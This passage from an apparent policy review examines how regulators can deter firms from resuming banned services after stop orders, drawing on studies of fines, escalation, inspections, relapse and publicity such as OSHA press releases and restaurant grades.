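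The findings on size and certainty fit together fairly well because the expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Raising the maximum fine achieves little when nobody expects to pay one. This may be why a single fine had such a large effect on paper mills in states where fines were so rare that mills learned something new from even one. If a regulator already catches most firms that resume but fines them less than they earn, it needs to raise the fines. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* makes the related theoretical point that when regulators also reward firms with good records, the chance and size of a penalty can be complements, and the largest possible penalty may not be the best one.

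### Higher penalties for repeat violators

Many regulators raise the penalty with each violation. The EPA's air pollution programme does this formally by labelling some plants "high priority violators", then inspecting them more often and fining them more heavily. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that received this label in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had another minor release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. It left the high priority category in 2013, after investing in pollution controls.

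To estimate what escalation achieves, Blundell and colleagues modelled how plants decide when to invest in such controls, using over 2.3 million quarterly plant records from 2007 to 2013. They then simulated a system in which every violator faced the same fines. In the version published in 2020, they estimated that pollution damages under this system would rise by 164% if total fines did not change, and that regulators would have to impose 519% more in fines to keep damages at their existing level.

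Escalation works in this model because a plant can avoid the high fines by fixing its equipment. Most of the benefit comes from the threat of those fines, which regulators seldom have to impose. A 2019 draft of the study estimated that the high priority violator label itself cost a plant, on average, the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter, possibly because it damaged the plant's reputation locally. In the same draft, even steeper fines for high priority violators would have had only a small effect on pollution.

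These figures come from a simulation, and no regulator has tested them in practice. They depend on plants planning ahead roughly as the model assumes, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than the exact percentages.

*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. The study examined 1,001 large industrial plants regulated under the Clean Water Act between 2000 and 2006, and defined frequent violators as those with four or more months of serious violations. Regulators fined these plants about six times as much per violation as the others. Shimshack and Ward asked whether these higher fines were a good use of a limited enforcement budget.

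| | Frequent violators | Infrequent violators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plants | About 20% | About 80% |
| Violations per 100 months | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Average fine per violation, counting unfined violations as zero | $3,076 | $498 |
| Extra fines needed to prevent one more violation | About $32,000 | About $3,000 |

The last row follows from their estimates. Imposing fines takes staff time and leads to appeals and political pressure. Suppose a regulator raises the average fine by $100 per violation. If behaviour stays the same, it must impose about $1,300 more in fines on a frequent violator over 100 months, but only about $40 more on an infrequent one. Frequent violators responded more strongly in absolute terms, but not by enough to offset this difference in fines. One more unit of enforcement effort therefore prevented about ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent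 violators.

Shimshack and Ward did not measure enforcement costs directly but assumed that they rise in proportion to the fine. In their main analysis, they also treated each plant as permanently either a frequent or an infrequent violator. This leaves out the incentive central to the air pollution study, in which plants clean up to leave the worse category.

The two results are compatible if escalation is valuable but regulators already use enough of it. The air pollution simulation found a large loss from abolishing escalation and little gain from making it steeper. Shimshack and Ward considered small changes to existing practice and stressed that they were not recommending equal penalties for frequent and infrequent violators.

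Their argument supports a severe penalty the first time a firm disobeys a stop order. If most firms obey, the regulator will rarely have to impose it, so maintaining the threat takes few resources. The air pollution study also gives a reason to offer firms a way back to normal treatment, because a firm that will face the highest penalty whatever it does gains nothing by improving.

### Reoffending after different sanctions

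Wang and colleagues compared what firms do after different kinds of punishment, using 1,010 decisions against Chinese listed companies for false accounts between 2007 and 2019. About 32% of the decisions concerned repeat offences, and nearly 54% of repeat offenders broke the rules again within two years.

The companies faced three kinds of sanction. The national securities regulator imposed administrative sanctions, mainly fines and warnings, in the most serious cases. Its regional offices used supervisory measures, such as ordering a company to correct its conduct. The stock exchanges publicly criticised companies for minor offences. After allowing for differences between companies, Wang and colleagues reported less reoffending after administrative sanctions and supervisory measures, and more after public criticism by the exchanges.

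In the raw figures, repeat offences made up about 43% of the cases that ended in administrative sanctions, 25% of those that ended in supervisory measures and 46% of those handled by the exchanges. Wang and colleagues compared the sanction used in each case with whether the case was a first or repeat offence, so part of the pattern may reflect how officials treat repeat offenders rather than how companies respond to punishment. They note that fines and warnings became much more common for later offences.

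The supervisory measures are the most relevant to stop orders, because they require a company to correct its conduct and usually carry no fine. They appear to have worked, whereas similar measures had no detectable effect on the paper mills. One possible reason for the difference is that a Chinese company that ignored a notice could expect an administrative sanction next.

American prosecutors can either obtain a guilty plea, which gives the company a criminal conviction, or agree to defer or drop the prosecution if the company meets conditions. These often include a new compliance programme and an independent monitor. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can bring the charges. Critics consider such agreements too lenient.

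Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, compared American public companies before and after they settled federal criminal cases, either by pleading guilty or on terms that avoided conviction. Companies that avoided conviction were less likely afterwards to face another federal prosecution or action for accounting misconduct. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar improvement. However, those that avoided conviction were also more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

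The results are associations, because prosecutors do not choose between these settlements at random. Larger companies, for example, were more likely to get an agreement. Shirley also cites research by Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while they had a monitor and more after the monitor left. This suggests that supervision restrained some companies without changing them permanently, and that violations could also rise when a stop order's monitoring period ends.

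In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, said that 10–20% of large corporate criminal resolutions involved repeat offenders. In Shirley's sample of 212 settlements between 2001 and 2018, 28 (13%) were with a company that had already settled in that period. Both figures are shares of settlements, not companies, so neither is a reoffending rate. They also exclude crimes that prosecutors never discovered or chose not to pursue.

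Monaco told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct, with less weight on old cases, and generally to avoid giving the same company one deferred prosecution after another. In May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its own policy to put more emphasis on rewarding companies that come forward. It promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. These can include a record of similar crimes, so repeat offenders may lose this protection.

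### Punishing managers as well as the company

There is a strong theoretical case for penalizing managers personally, because a manager who expects to leave before the regulator acts may not care about a fine the company will pay later. The company can sometimes reimburse a manager's fine, but it cannot take on a manager's prison sentence.

The best evidence in these studies is indirect and comes from water pollution reporting. Under the Clean Water Act, a company that reports excess pollution usually faces a modest fine, while an employee who falsifies the report can go to prison. If employees were hiding violations, we would expect plants to report more of them when an inspector was present. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference at the paper mills. This fits the idea that personal liability keeps reports honest, but employees may have been honest anyway, or plants may have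 cleaned up briefly for inspections, which mills generally knew about in advance.

Prosecuting only the company may not punish its leaders. Shirley cites a study by Garrett and colleagues, who found that chief executives were more likely to leave in the year their company was prosecuted, but found no evidence that those who stayed took a pay cut.

None of this directly tests whether the threat of prison stops managers from resuming a banned service. Still, the case for personal liability is stronger for disobeying a stop order than for most corporate offences. Prosecutors often struggle to show who in a large company knew about a violation, but when a regulator has delivered an order to named managers, they will find it much harder to claim that they did not know.

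### Fines that nobody collects

If the regulator never collects a fine, the firm faces little more than legal fees and bad publicity. In 2014, journalists at the American radio network NPR and the trade publication *Mine Safety and Health News* compared federal records of mine safety fines with records of injuries. They found that about 2,700 mine operators owed nearly $70 million in overdue penalties, and that many of their mines kept operating. Injury rates at mines with overdue fines were 50% higher than at mines that paid.

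The comparison suggests that regulators were failing to collect from some of the operators they had most reason to deter. It does not show that unpaid fines caused the injuries, since an operator that is short of money or badly run may neglect both its bills and its safety equipment.

Raising fines is a poor substitute for collecting them reliably. In the earlier example, if the chance of collection falls from 60% to 10%, the fine needed rises from about 4.2 million euros to 25 million, which the firm may be unable to pay. Other firms may also learn that the regulator rarely collects fines, which would weaken the general deterrence that accounted for most of the effect at the paper mills.

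A regulator can improve its chances of collecting a penalty by securing the money before the firm has a reason to hide it. If the law allows, it could require a deposit when it issues the stop order and return the money once the firm has complied. It could also refuse reinstatement until the firm has paid, although this gives no leverage over a firm willing to operate without permission.

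## Inspecting after the order

A regulator can penalise a firm for disobeying a stop order only if it discovers that the service has restarted. In the Brazilian Amazon, inspectors seldom returned to embargoed land, and farmers went on using most of it. A regulator must decide how often to return, which firms to visit first, whether to warn them and what to do if it finds the service running. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from ordinary pollution and safety inspections, but some of it is experimental, which is unusual in research on enforcement.

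### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they took a sample of 960 plants, nearly half of them in textiles, and doubled the inspection rate at 480 chosen at random. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on punishments did not know which plants had been chosen for extra inspections.

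In the year before the trial, the regulator took readings at about 42% of the plants, and roughly 85% of those had at least one reading above the legal limit. But the extra inspections increased compliance only slightly and barely changed average pollution. In a survey at the end of the trial, about 60% of readings in the comparison group were within the limit, and the extra inspections added only two or three percentage points.

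Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. They estimate that when the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one visit a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though the ratio depends on their model of how plants and officials behave. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, so its own targeting could have been better too.

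Weak follow-up may be another reason firms resume services after being ordered to stop. Estimates in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) imply that the regulator took no further action about 80% of the time when a plant's latest reading was up to twice the limit, and about 70% of the time when it was more than five times the limit. An extra visit was therefore unlikely to lead to action against a plant with a moderate breach.

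When the regulator did punish plants, it closed them. A "closure notice" gave a plant 15 days to reduce its pollution, and a "closure direction" required it to shut immediately. The regulator could also have a plant's water or electricity cut off, which is a form of incapacitation. In the year before the trial, it issued seven or eight closure directions for every 100 plants but cut off utilities at about six of the 960 plants. A few plants posted a bank guarantee against future misconduct, which is similar to the deposit a regulator might demand with a stop order.

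One plant's records show how slow the process could be. Inspectors visited on 5 September 2008, but the regulator did not order the plant to close until 12 January 2009. The plant installed pollution-control equipment on 28 January. Inspectors returned on 31 January and 4 February and apparently found the equipment inadequate, but the regulator did not order closure again until 22 May. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator lifted the order on 24 June, eight days after a final inspection. The records do not show that the regulator lifted the first order before issuing the second, so the plant may have been running without permission in between.

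Shortly before the final survey, some plants also received a letter reminding them of their pollution limits. Duflo and colleagues found that the letter had no significant effect.

Stop orders make inspections easier to target because they give the regulator a short list of firms to check. The regulator can visit all of them often and still spend less than it would on occasional visits to a whole industry.

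### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections did much more in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs or wages, and no sign that inspections hurt sales or put employers out of business.

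Random selection matters because agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident or complaint, when injuries would probably have fallen even without an inspection. Even studies that match inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a plan for a randomised trial of federal inspections.

One possible reason the results differ from those in Gujarat is that the Indian plants in the comparison group already received about one inspection a year, so the trial mostly measured the effect of a second visit. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers research on safety enforcement from 1990 to 2013. A summary of its findings, *Research: Penalties make workplaces safer* (2015), reports that a workplace's first inspection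 seems to bring the largest gain in compliance.

The other possible reason is that safety partly pays for itself, because an employer that prevents injuries saves on insurance. A factory that treats its waste water mostly just spends money. A firm under a stop order is more like the factory, since obeying usually costs it revenue. The Californian result may therefore overstate what a single visit would achieve after a stop order.

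### Inspections, warnings and closures in Kenya

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) studied inspectors in Kenya who could recommend closure. The trial covered 1,348 public and private health facilities, many of them one-room clinics, in three counties. The researchers grouped the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly assigned 186 markets to a new inspection system. The other 87 kept the old system, under which the government inspected about 4% of facilities a year. Assigning whole markets let the researchers see whether new clinics replaced those that closed.

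Inspectors scored each facility on a patient safety checklist, and the score determined what happened next.

| Score | Next step |
|---|---|
| Under 10%, or no valid licence | Immediate closure |
| 11–40% | Another inspection after 3 months |
| 41–60% | Another inspection after 6 months |
| 61–75% | Another inspection after 12 months |
| Above 75% | Another inspection after 24 months |

A facility scoring between 11% and 60% also faced closure if it had not reached a higher band by its third inspection.

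Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the research team scored the facilities itself. Facilities in the inspected markets scored 5.2 percentage points higher than those in the other markets, an improvement of 15%. Private facilities improved more than public ones. The largest gains were in buildings, equipment and the more expensive supplies, so facilities did more than put up the posters the checklist asked for. Each visit cost about $165, including the visits needed to enforce warnings and closures.

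In 96 of the inspected markets, inspectors also posted each facility's grade, from A to D, where patients could see it, and officials handed out 65,000 flyers explaining the results. These markets did no better than those with inspections alone. One possible reason is that patients could already see much of what the checklist measured, such as whether a nurse used a new needle.

The closures were less successful than the inspections. The government closed 24% of the private facilities in the inspected markets at some point. It closed 45% of those without a licence, although the rules required it to close them all. It took an average of 70 days to enforce a closure after an inspector recommended it, when the protocol allowed one day. Many facilities then reopened, most without getting the licence they needed.

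By the end of the study, about 24% of the initially unlicensed facilities in the uninspected markets had gone out of business. The share was only 8.9 percentage points higher in the inspected markets, even though the government had closed nearly half of such facilities there. New unlicensed clinics also opened, and unlicensed clinics as a group kept roughly the same number of patients. A regulator that reported only its closures would have greatly overstated its effect.

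Bedoya and colleagues calculated that 87% of the safety improvement for the average patient came from facilities that stayed open and got better, and only 5% from worse ones closing. The inspections therefore worked mainly by changing how facilities behaved, and did much less to remove clinics that could reopen cheaply. These clinics stood to gain the most when inspectors did not return soon after a closure, and the delays may have taught them that enforcement was weak.

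### How long compliance lasts

Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied what happened after pollution inspectors left China's provinces. Between 2015 and 2017, the central government sent teams to every mainland province for about a month each to check how well local officials were enforcing pollution rules. The teams investigated more than 135,000 complaints and punished over 29,000 companies, with fines averaging about $7,700 per company.

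The researchers used air quality readings from the monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants in six provinces. While the inspectors were in a province, sulphur dioxide near its plants fell by 25–27% compared with levels near plants in cities not under inspection. It returned to its previous level within two to three months of the inspectors leaving.

Coal plants can easily reverse this kind of improvement. They remove sulphur dioxide with a device called a scrubber, and by one estimate, running it costs the equivalent of a quarter of a generator's profit margin. A manager can run the scrubber while inspectors are nearby and turn it off afterwards. Karplus and Wu also conclude that the plants probably already knew how to comply, and that the inspections only temporarily changed their incentives.

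The air monitors were automated and central government officials had access to the data, so they could have seen the relapse. Plants that answered to the central government relapsed sooner than those that answered to the city, which may mean that local officials struggled to enforce rules against firms that outranked them. Continuous monitoring was therefore not enough without someone willing and able to act on the readings.

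Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found a longer-lasting effect from the first round of the same inspections in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China*. Pollution fell in the inspected provinces' cities and stayed lower afterwards, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarse particles. The two studies measured different things, since a city's air also depends on factories and other sources, which may have kept up their improvements after the power plants relapsed. But their findings on sulphur dioxide conflict, so the two-to-three-month figure is not a general rule, though it is a warning that compliance can fade quickly.

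The Kenyan improvements also seem to have lasted. In markets last inspected about ten months before the final survey, scores were 7 percentage points higher than in uninspected markets. In those last inspected about seven months before, scores were 4 points higher. The first group had also received more inspections, which could have hidden some decline. Still, a clinic that has bought equipment or repaired its building has little reason to reverse those changes after the inspector leaves.

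A firm ordered to stop a service usually has to keep complying, not just stop once. If it keeps its staff, equipment and customer list, it can restart in a day, so the regulator needs to keep checking for longer. If it has sold the equipment or ended its contracts, restarting takes time and money, so the regulator can visit less often.

The EPA sent its inspectors home during the US government shutdown of 2018–19. Energy Central's *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped* reports that particulate pollution, or soot, rose by 15–19% at nearly 200 coal plants. Regulators do not measure soot at the smokestack. According to E&E News' story of the same name, the researchers' best guess is that plants saved money by temporarily switching off their soot controls. They did not observe this, but the case suggests that firms can respond within weeks when inspections stop.

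### Nursing homes that pass and then relapse

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar pattern among nursing homes. In the late 1990s, officials often cancelled sanctions before they took effect, because homes had a grace period to fix their problems. The federal agency in charge responded by requiring immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. GAO reviewed the results in *Nursing Homes* (2007) and concluded that enforcement still had not deterred some homes from harming residents again.

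GAO (2007) testified that the immediate sanctions appeared to have produced only temporary compliance in some homes with long records of violations. A news report, *Oversight of Nursing Homes Is Criticized* (2007), explains that these sanctions were often delayed because homes still got a grace period. Officials rarely tried to exclude a home from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and when they did, the home often improved, avoided the penalty and then relapsed.

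Fines did not make up for this gap. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that the median fine was between $350 and $500 a day, although the law allowed up to $3,000, and that the government did not collect until the home had exhausted its appeals.

GAO's findings cover some of the worst homes, so they do not show how a typical home responds. But they reveal a problem with ending a sanction after one good inspection. A home could escape exclusion by complying just long enough to pass, and then had less reason to keep complying. Before reinstating a firm, a regulator could instead require several clean checks over some months. It could also suspend the original penalty without cancelling it, so that a relapse would bring it back without a new case.

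### Checks that firms can predict

If a firm knows when the inspector will come, it can comply for that day only. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found evidence of this in American air quality data. Under the Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations collect a sample once every six days, on a fixed cycle. Zou used satellite data to compare the air around these stations on sampling days and on other days.

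The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, by an average of 1.6%, according to Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). It also reports that when officials retired a station, pollution on its former monitoring days rose to match the other days, so the gap is unlikely to have come from something else that followed the same six-day cycle.

A gap of 1.6% is small, but it is an average for the air around a station. Many polluters contribute to that air, so a few firms could be changing their behaviour much more. The places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study.

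Local governments may also have played a part, since the officials who helped run the monitoring had their own reasons to want a good reading. Zou found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, and that the difference from unmonitored days was largest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard.

In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for air monitors that stopped sampling when local officials expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found groups with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. These patterns do not prove intent in every case, but they suggest that a regulator should be wary of relying on a firm's own reports that it has stopped, especially if the firm can choose which days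 to report.

These studies support surprise visits only indirectly, since neither compares announced and unannounced inspections of the same kind of firm. The Chinese inspection teams did not tell individual firms when they would visit, but firms could learn that a team was in the province and when it had left. To prevent a relapse, a regulator therefore has to keep firms uncertain about when the inspection period will end, as well as about the day of each visit.

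The firm in the earlier example, which earns 50,000 euros a day from a banned service, breaks even when the daily chance of detection is about 8.3%. That means an average of one surprise visit every 12 days if inspectors always notice the service, or one every six days if they notice it only half the time.

If the regulator instead visits every twelfth day without fail, the firm can close on that day and run the service on the other 11, earning 550,000 euros between visits with no risk of being caught. The regulator would pay for the same number of visits without deterring the firm from resuming the service.

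### What has to follow a bad result

Tompa and colleagues' review suggests that inspections need to be backed by penalties. It found strong evidence that inspections leading to a citation or penalty reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. Similarly, at the American paper mills, fines reduced violations, while formal actions without fines had no detectable effect.

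Part of the difference could come from the workplaces themselves, because inspectors who issued no penalty may have found nothing wrong, leaving less to improve. The evidence is also weaker than the word "strong" suggests. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) reviewed much of the same field and rated the evidence as low to very low quality. It found the effect of fines uncertain and called for randomised trials.

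In American construction, the effect of a return visit may also depend on who makes it. Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found that repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only in states where federal rather than state officials carry out the inspections. State inspectors also seemed to enforce the construction rules less strictly, which may be why their return visits achieved less. But states that run their own inspections may differ from the others in ways that also affect safety.

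After a stop order, a regulator has less to decide than in an ordinary safety inspection, because the order already requires the firm to stop. An inspector who finds the service still running has found a breach and does not need to issue another warning. Regulators can set the response in advance, for example a daily penalty that starts on the date of the finding, and a request to a court or utility to cut off the service if it is still running a week later. When each finding has to wait for a separate decision, the response can take months, as with the 70-day delay in Kenya and the 107 days between the second follow-up visit and the second closure order in Gujarat.

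### Violations in another office's territory

When one office watches a firm closely, the firm may behave better only in that office's area. *The Impact of Information Frictions Within Regulators* (Raghunandan and Ruchti, 2024) found that firms OSHA had caught breaking safety rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Violations in one state did not prompt OSHA to inspect the firm's sites elsewhere, and when inspectors in another state did catch the firm, the penalties were lower.

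Raghunandan and Ruchti think that OSHA's offices fail to share information because inspections are organised state by state. A firm with a record in Ohio may look like a first-time offender in Texas. Managers may have spent their safety budget where they expected the next inspection, and the results do not show that they deliberately moved dangerous work across state lines.

In either case, an office that relied only on local inspections would have overestimated how well its sanction worked. The same could happen when one regional office enforces a nationwide stop order. That office should send the order to every office that could come across the firm and ask them to report any sightings of the service. The shared record should list the owners and premises as well as the company name, so that inspectors can recognise the business if it changes its name.

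### When to return after a stop order

None of these studies tested different schedules for checking firms that a regulator had ordered to stop, so setting a reasonable schedule requires some judgement as well as their findings.

Regulators should make the first check as soon as the order takes effect. It shows whether the firm has stopped at all, which lets the regulator distinguish later resumption from a refusal to stop, and it provides a dated record for calculating any daily penalty. An official can check an online service remotely every day at little cost, and regulators can partly automate such checks, including tests of AI models. An official usually has to visit a kitchen or factory in person, although electricity use and delivery records can help show which visits are most urgent.

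Inspectors should visit often and unannounced during the first three months, including at least some visits at night or on weekends if the service could run then. The Chinese power plants took two to three months to return fully to their old pollution levels, so a regulator that stopped checking after four weeks could have recorded a success just before the relapse. Firms that earn the most from each day of service and can restart most easily need the most visits. Firms with earlier violations also need more frequent visits.

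After that, the regulator can space out visits to firms that pass, as the Kenyan system did with intervals of 3 to 24 months. Only 6% of inspected Kenyan facilities completed the full cycle of three inspections during the trial, so the longer intervals remain largely untested. Longer intervals also suit a clinic making gradual improvements better than a firm that could resume the service overnight. A regulator might use them only once the firm has dismantled the service, and return to frequent visits after any breach.

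Regulators should begin a new round of checks when they reinstate a service. The nursing homes relapsed after they had escaped a sanction, and a regulator loses much of its leverage when it lifts the order. If the regulator approved the service on condition that the firm fixed a fault, inspectors need to test for that fault again once the service is back in normal use, because a firm can prepare a special version for the approval test.

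Finally, the regulator should keep a small share of its visits for firms chosen at random from the whole industry. The Gujarat trial suggests that these visits will find fewer serious violations than targeted ones, but they can reach businesses that are missing from the regulator's list of sanctioned firms. A sanctioned business may have reopened under a name the regulator does not know, and in Kenya new unlicensed clinics replaced some that had closed.

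## Publishing the order

Publishing a stop order costs a regulator almost nothing, while inspections are expensive. Publicity can discourage a firm from resuming by driving away its customers. It can also lead investors, insurers and business partners to put pressure on the firm, or warn other firms.

Publishing an order deters a firm only if customers see the notice before they buy, dislike what they read and can buy elsewhere. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurants in San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants, compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for low scorers cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. But in Kenya, posting clinics' grades added nothing to the effect of inspections.

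Publishing an order deters other firms only if they hear about it and believe that the same thing could happen to them. It can deter them even if the named firm's customers do not care.

To put pressure on a firm, investors, insurers and business partners need a reason to act and some power over it. For example, a bank might refuse the firm a loan, or an insurer might raise its premium. There is less direct evidence about these groups, but research on workers, who can also put pressure on a firm, suggests that such power matters.

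### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studies a policy OSHA adopted nationally in 2009. When an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions), the regional office was supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications.

This threshold allowed a fair comparison. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first should get a press release. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so firms had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the following three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of each fined workplace.

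Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Workplaces near a firm just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than those near a firm just below it. Johnson attributed the whole difference to the extra press releases and divided 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each release, a fall of 73% from the average of 2.3.

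The effect was a drop in violations of about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, and violations were still lower two to three years later. The estimates are imprecise, and the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 8% to 52% within 50 km. An earlier draft by Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors at any distance.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. *Regulation by Shaming*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health, explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected similar workplaces within 50 km about 311 times and found about 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that one inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30% and dividing by 48% gives 194, close to the published 210.

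The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, mainly because it counted only workplaces within 5 km. Both versions leave out any effect an inspection has on neighbouring firms, which makes press releases look better by comparison. OSHA cannot replace inspections with press releases, since it needs inspectors to find the violations it publicises.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that so many things affect safety that no one can credit a press release with improving it. Johnson's comparison addresses much of this objection, because most of those things should affect workplaces on both sides of the threshold equally. Foulke also pointed out that a firm with many small violations could escape publicity.

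Johnson thinks managers improved safety because they feared how their workers would react. Within 10 km of the named workplace, violations fell sharply in areas where unions were common and did not fall where they were rare. Firms reduced violations of other rules as much as violations of the rules the named workplace had broken, which suggests they were not responding by learning which rules OSHA cared about.

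This finding may not carry over to stop orders. Workers have an interest in their own safety, but they may be willing to keep running a banned service that harms only outsiders.

News coverage seems to matter too. Small newspapers were more likely to print the story, and the estimated effect was two to three times as large in areas where the main newspaper was small.

The policy lapsed when governments changed. OSHA's press releases stopped when Donald Trump took office in 2017, and the first new ones seemed to stress cooperation over enforcement, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. They stopped again in January 2025, as Humber complained in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*. By August 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* page again listed proposed fines against employers. Firms that expect such gaps have less reason to fear publicity.

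### Restaurant grades and the dispute over them

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of how disclosure can protect the public.

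*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the hospital figures with more data and concluded that the 20% fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then dropped sharply there in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues also noted that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospitalisations, so a study of only a few years can easily find an effect that is not there.

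In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison best accounts for the outbreak, so the 20% figure is unreliable. Grading may still have prevented some illness, because Ho and colleagues' improved tests could have missed even a substantial effect.

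The dispute was about illness rather than inspection scores. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003. Some of this rise could be due to generous marking, since an inspector may hesitate to take away a restaurant's A over a point or two. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found problems with how grading works in practice.

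### What happens to the named firm

Johnson's evidence is much stronger for neighbouring workplaces than for the ones OSHA named. The main analysis of neighbours used 9,761 inspections, compared with only 468 for named workplaces. Named workplaces seemed to improve, with 1.4 fewer violations per inspection. But without the inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident, the difference shrank to 0.6 and was no longer statistically significant. An earlier version, Johnson (2014), found that most estimates for named workplaces were insignificant and depended on how close to the threshold a fine had to be to be included.

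A press release names one workplace but can reach hundreds of others, so researchers have far more data on the others. Named firms are also hard to follow, particularly in construction, where the next inspection may be at a different site. And because OSHA had already inspected and fined the named workplaces, publicity had less left to improve. These reasons mostly explain why an effect on named firms would be hard to detect. But the effect may also actually be smaller, because a firm that has already lost its reputation may see little point in reforming if nobody will hear about it.

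Las Vegas provides better evidence on named firms. Its health inspectors give restaurants demerits, and a restaurant with ten or fewer normally gets an A. But a restaurant that has the same significant violation at two consecutive inspections drops one grade and must display the lower grade until its next inspection. Two restaurants with identical scores can therefore display different grades.

Makofske (2020), in *Disclosure Policies in Inspection Programs*, used this rule to compare 666 downgraded inspections with more than 42,000 that had similar scores but no downgrade. The downgraded restaurants received 17–27% fewer demerits at their next inspection. The lower figure comes from comparing restaurants with the same four previous scores, which makes it less likely that the improvement was just a recovery from an unusually bad day.

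This is fairly good evidence of specific deterrence, although a restaurant that has just repeated a violation may also know better than others what it needs to fix. Restaurants are also easy to pressure through publicity, because customers see the grade on the premises and moving is expensive for the owner.

### A register of repeat offenders

A register keeps an order visible after news coverage ends. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) created one for financial companies other than banks, such as mortgage lenders. Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, argued in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Final Rule* that lawbreakers treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that fraudsters caught in one part of the country start again in another. The CFPB also meant the register to help investors, creditors and business partners, according to Compliance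 Cohort's *CFPB Creates Registry to Detect Corporate Repeat Offenders*.

Companies had to send the CFPB a copy of each public order that a federal, state or local authority issued against them for breaking consumer protection law. They also had to give the laws concerned and the date the order would expire. Most companies the CFPB supervised had to name an executive who would state each year whether, to their knowledge, the company had breached any new order.

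The CFPB explained why it was abolishing the register in *Registry of Nonbank Covered Persons Subject to Certain Agency and Court Orders* (2025). The orders were already public, and state regulators kept many of them in a shared database. Running the register would take $2.5 million of government money and 10,400 hours of staff time a year. A company would spend about $350 to register an order and $2,100 on each annual statement. The CFPB also said that it had promoted the register as a list of repeat offenders, even though a single order was enough to put a company on it, and that it had never shown that repeat offending was common.

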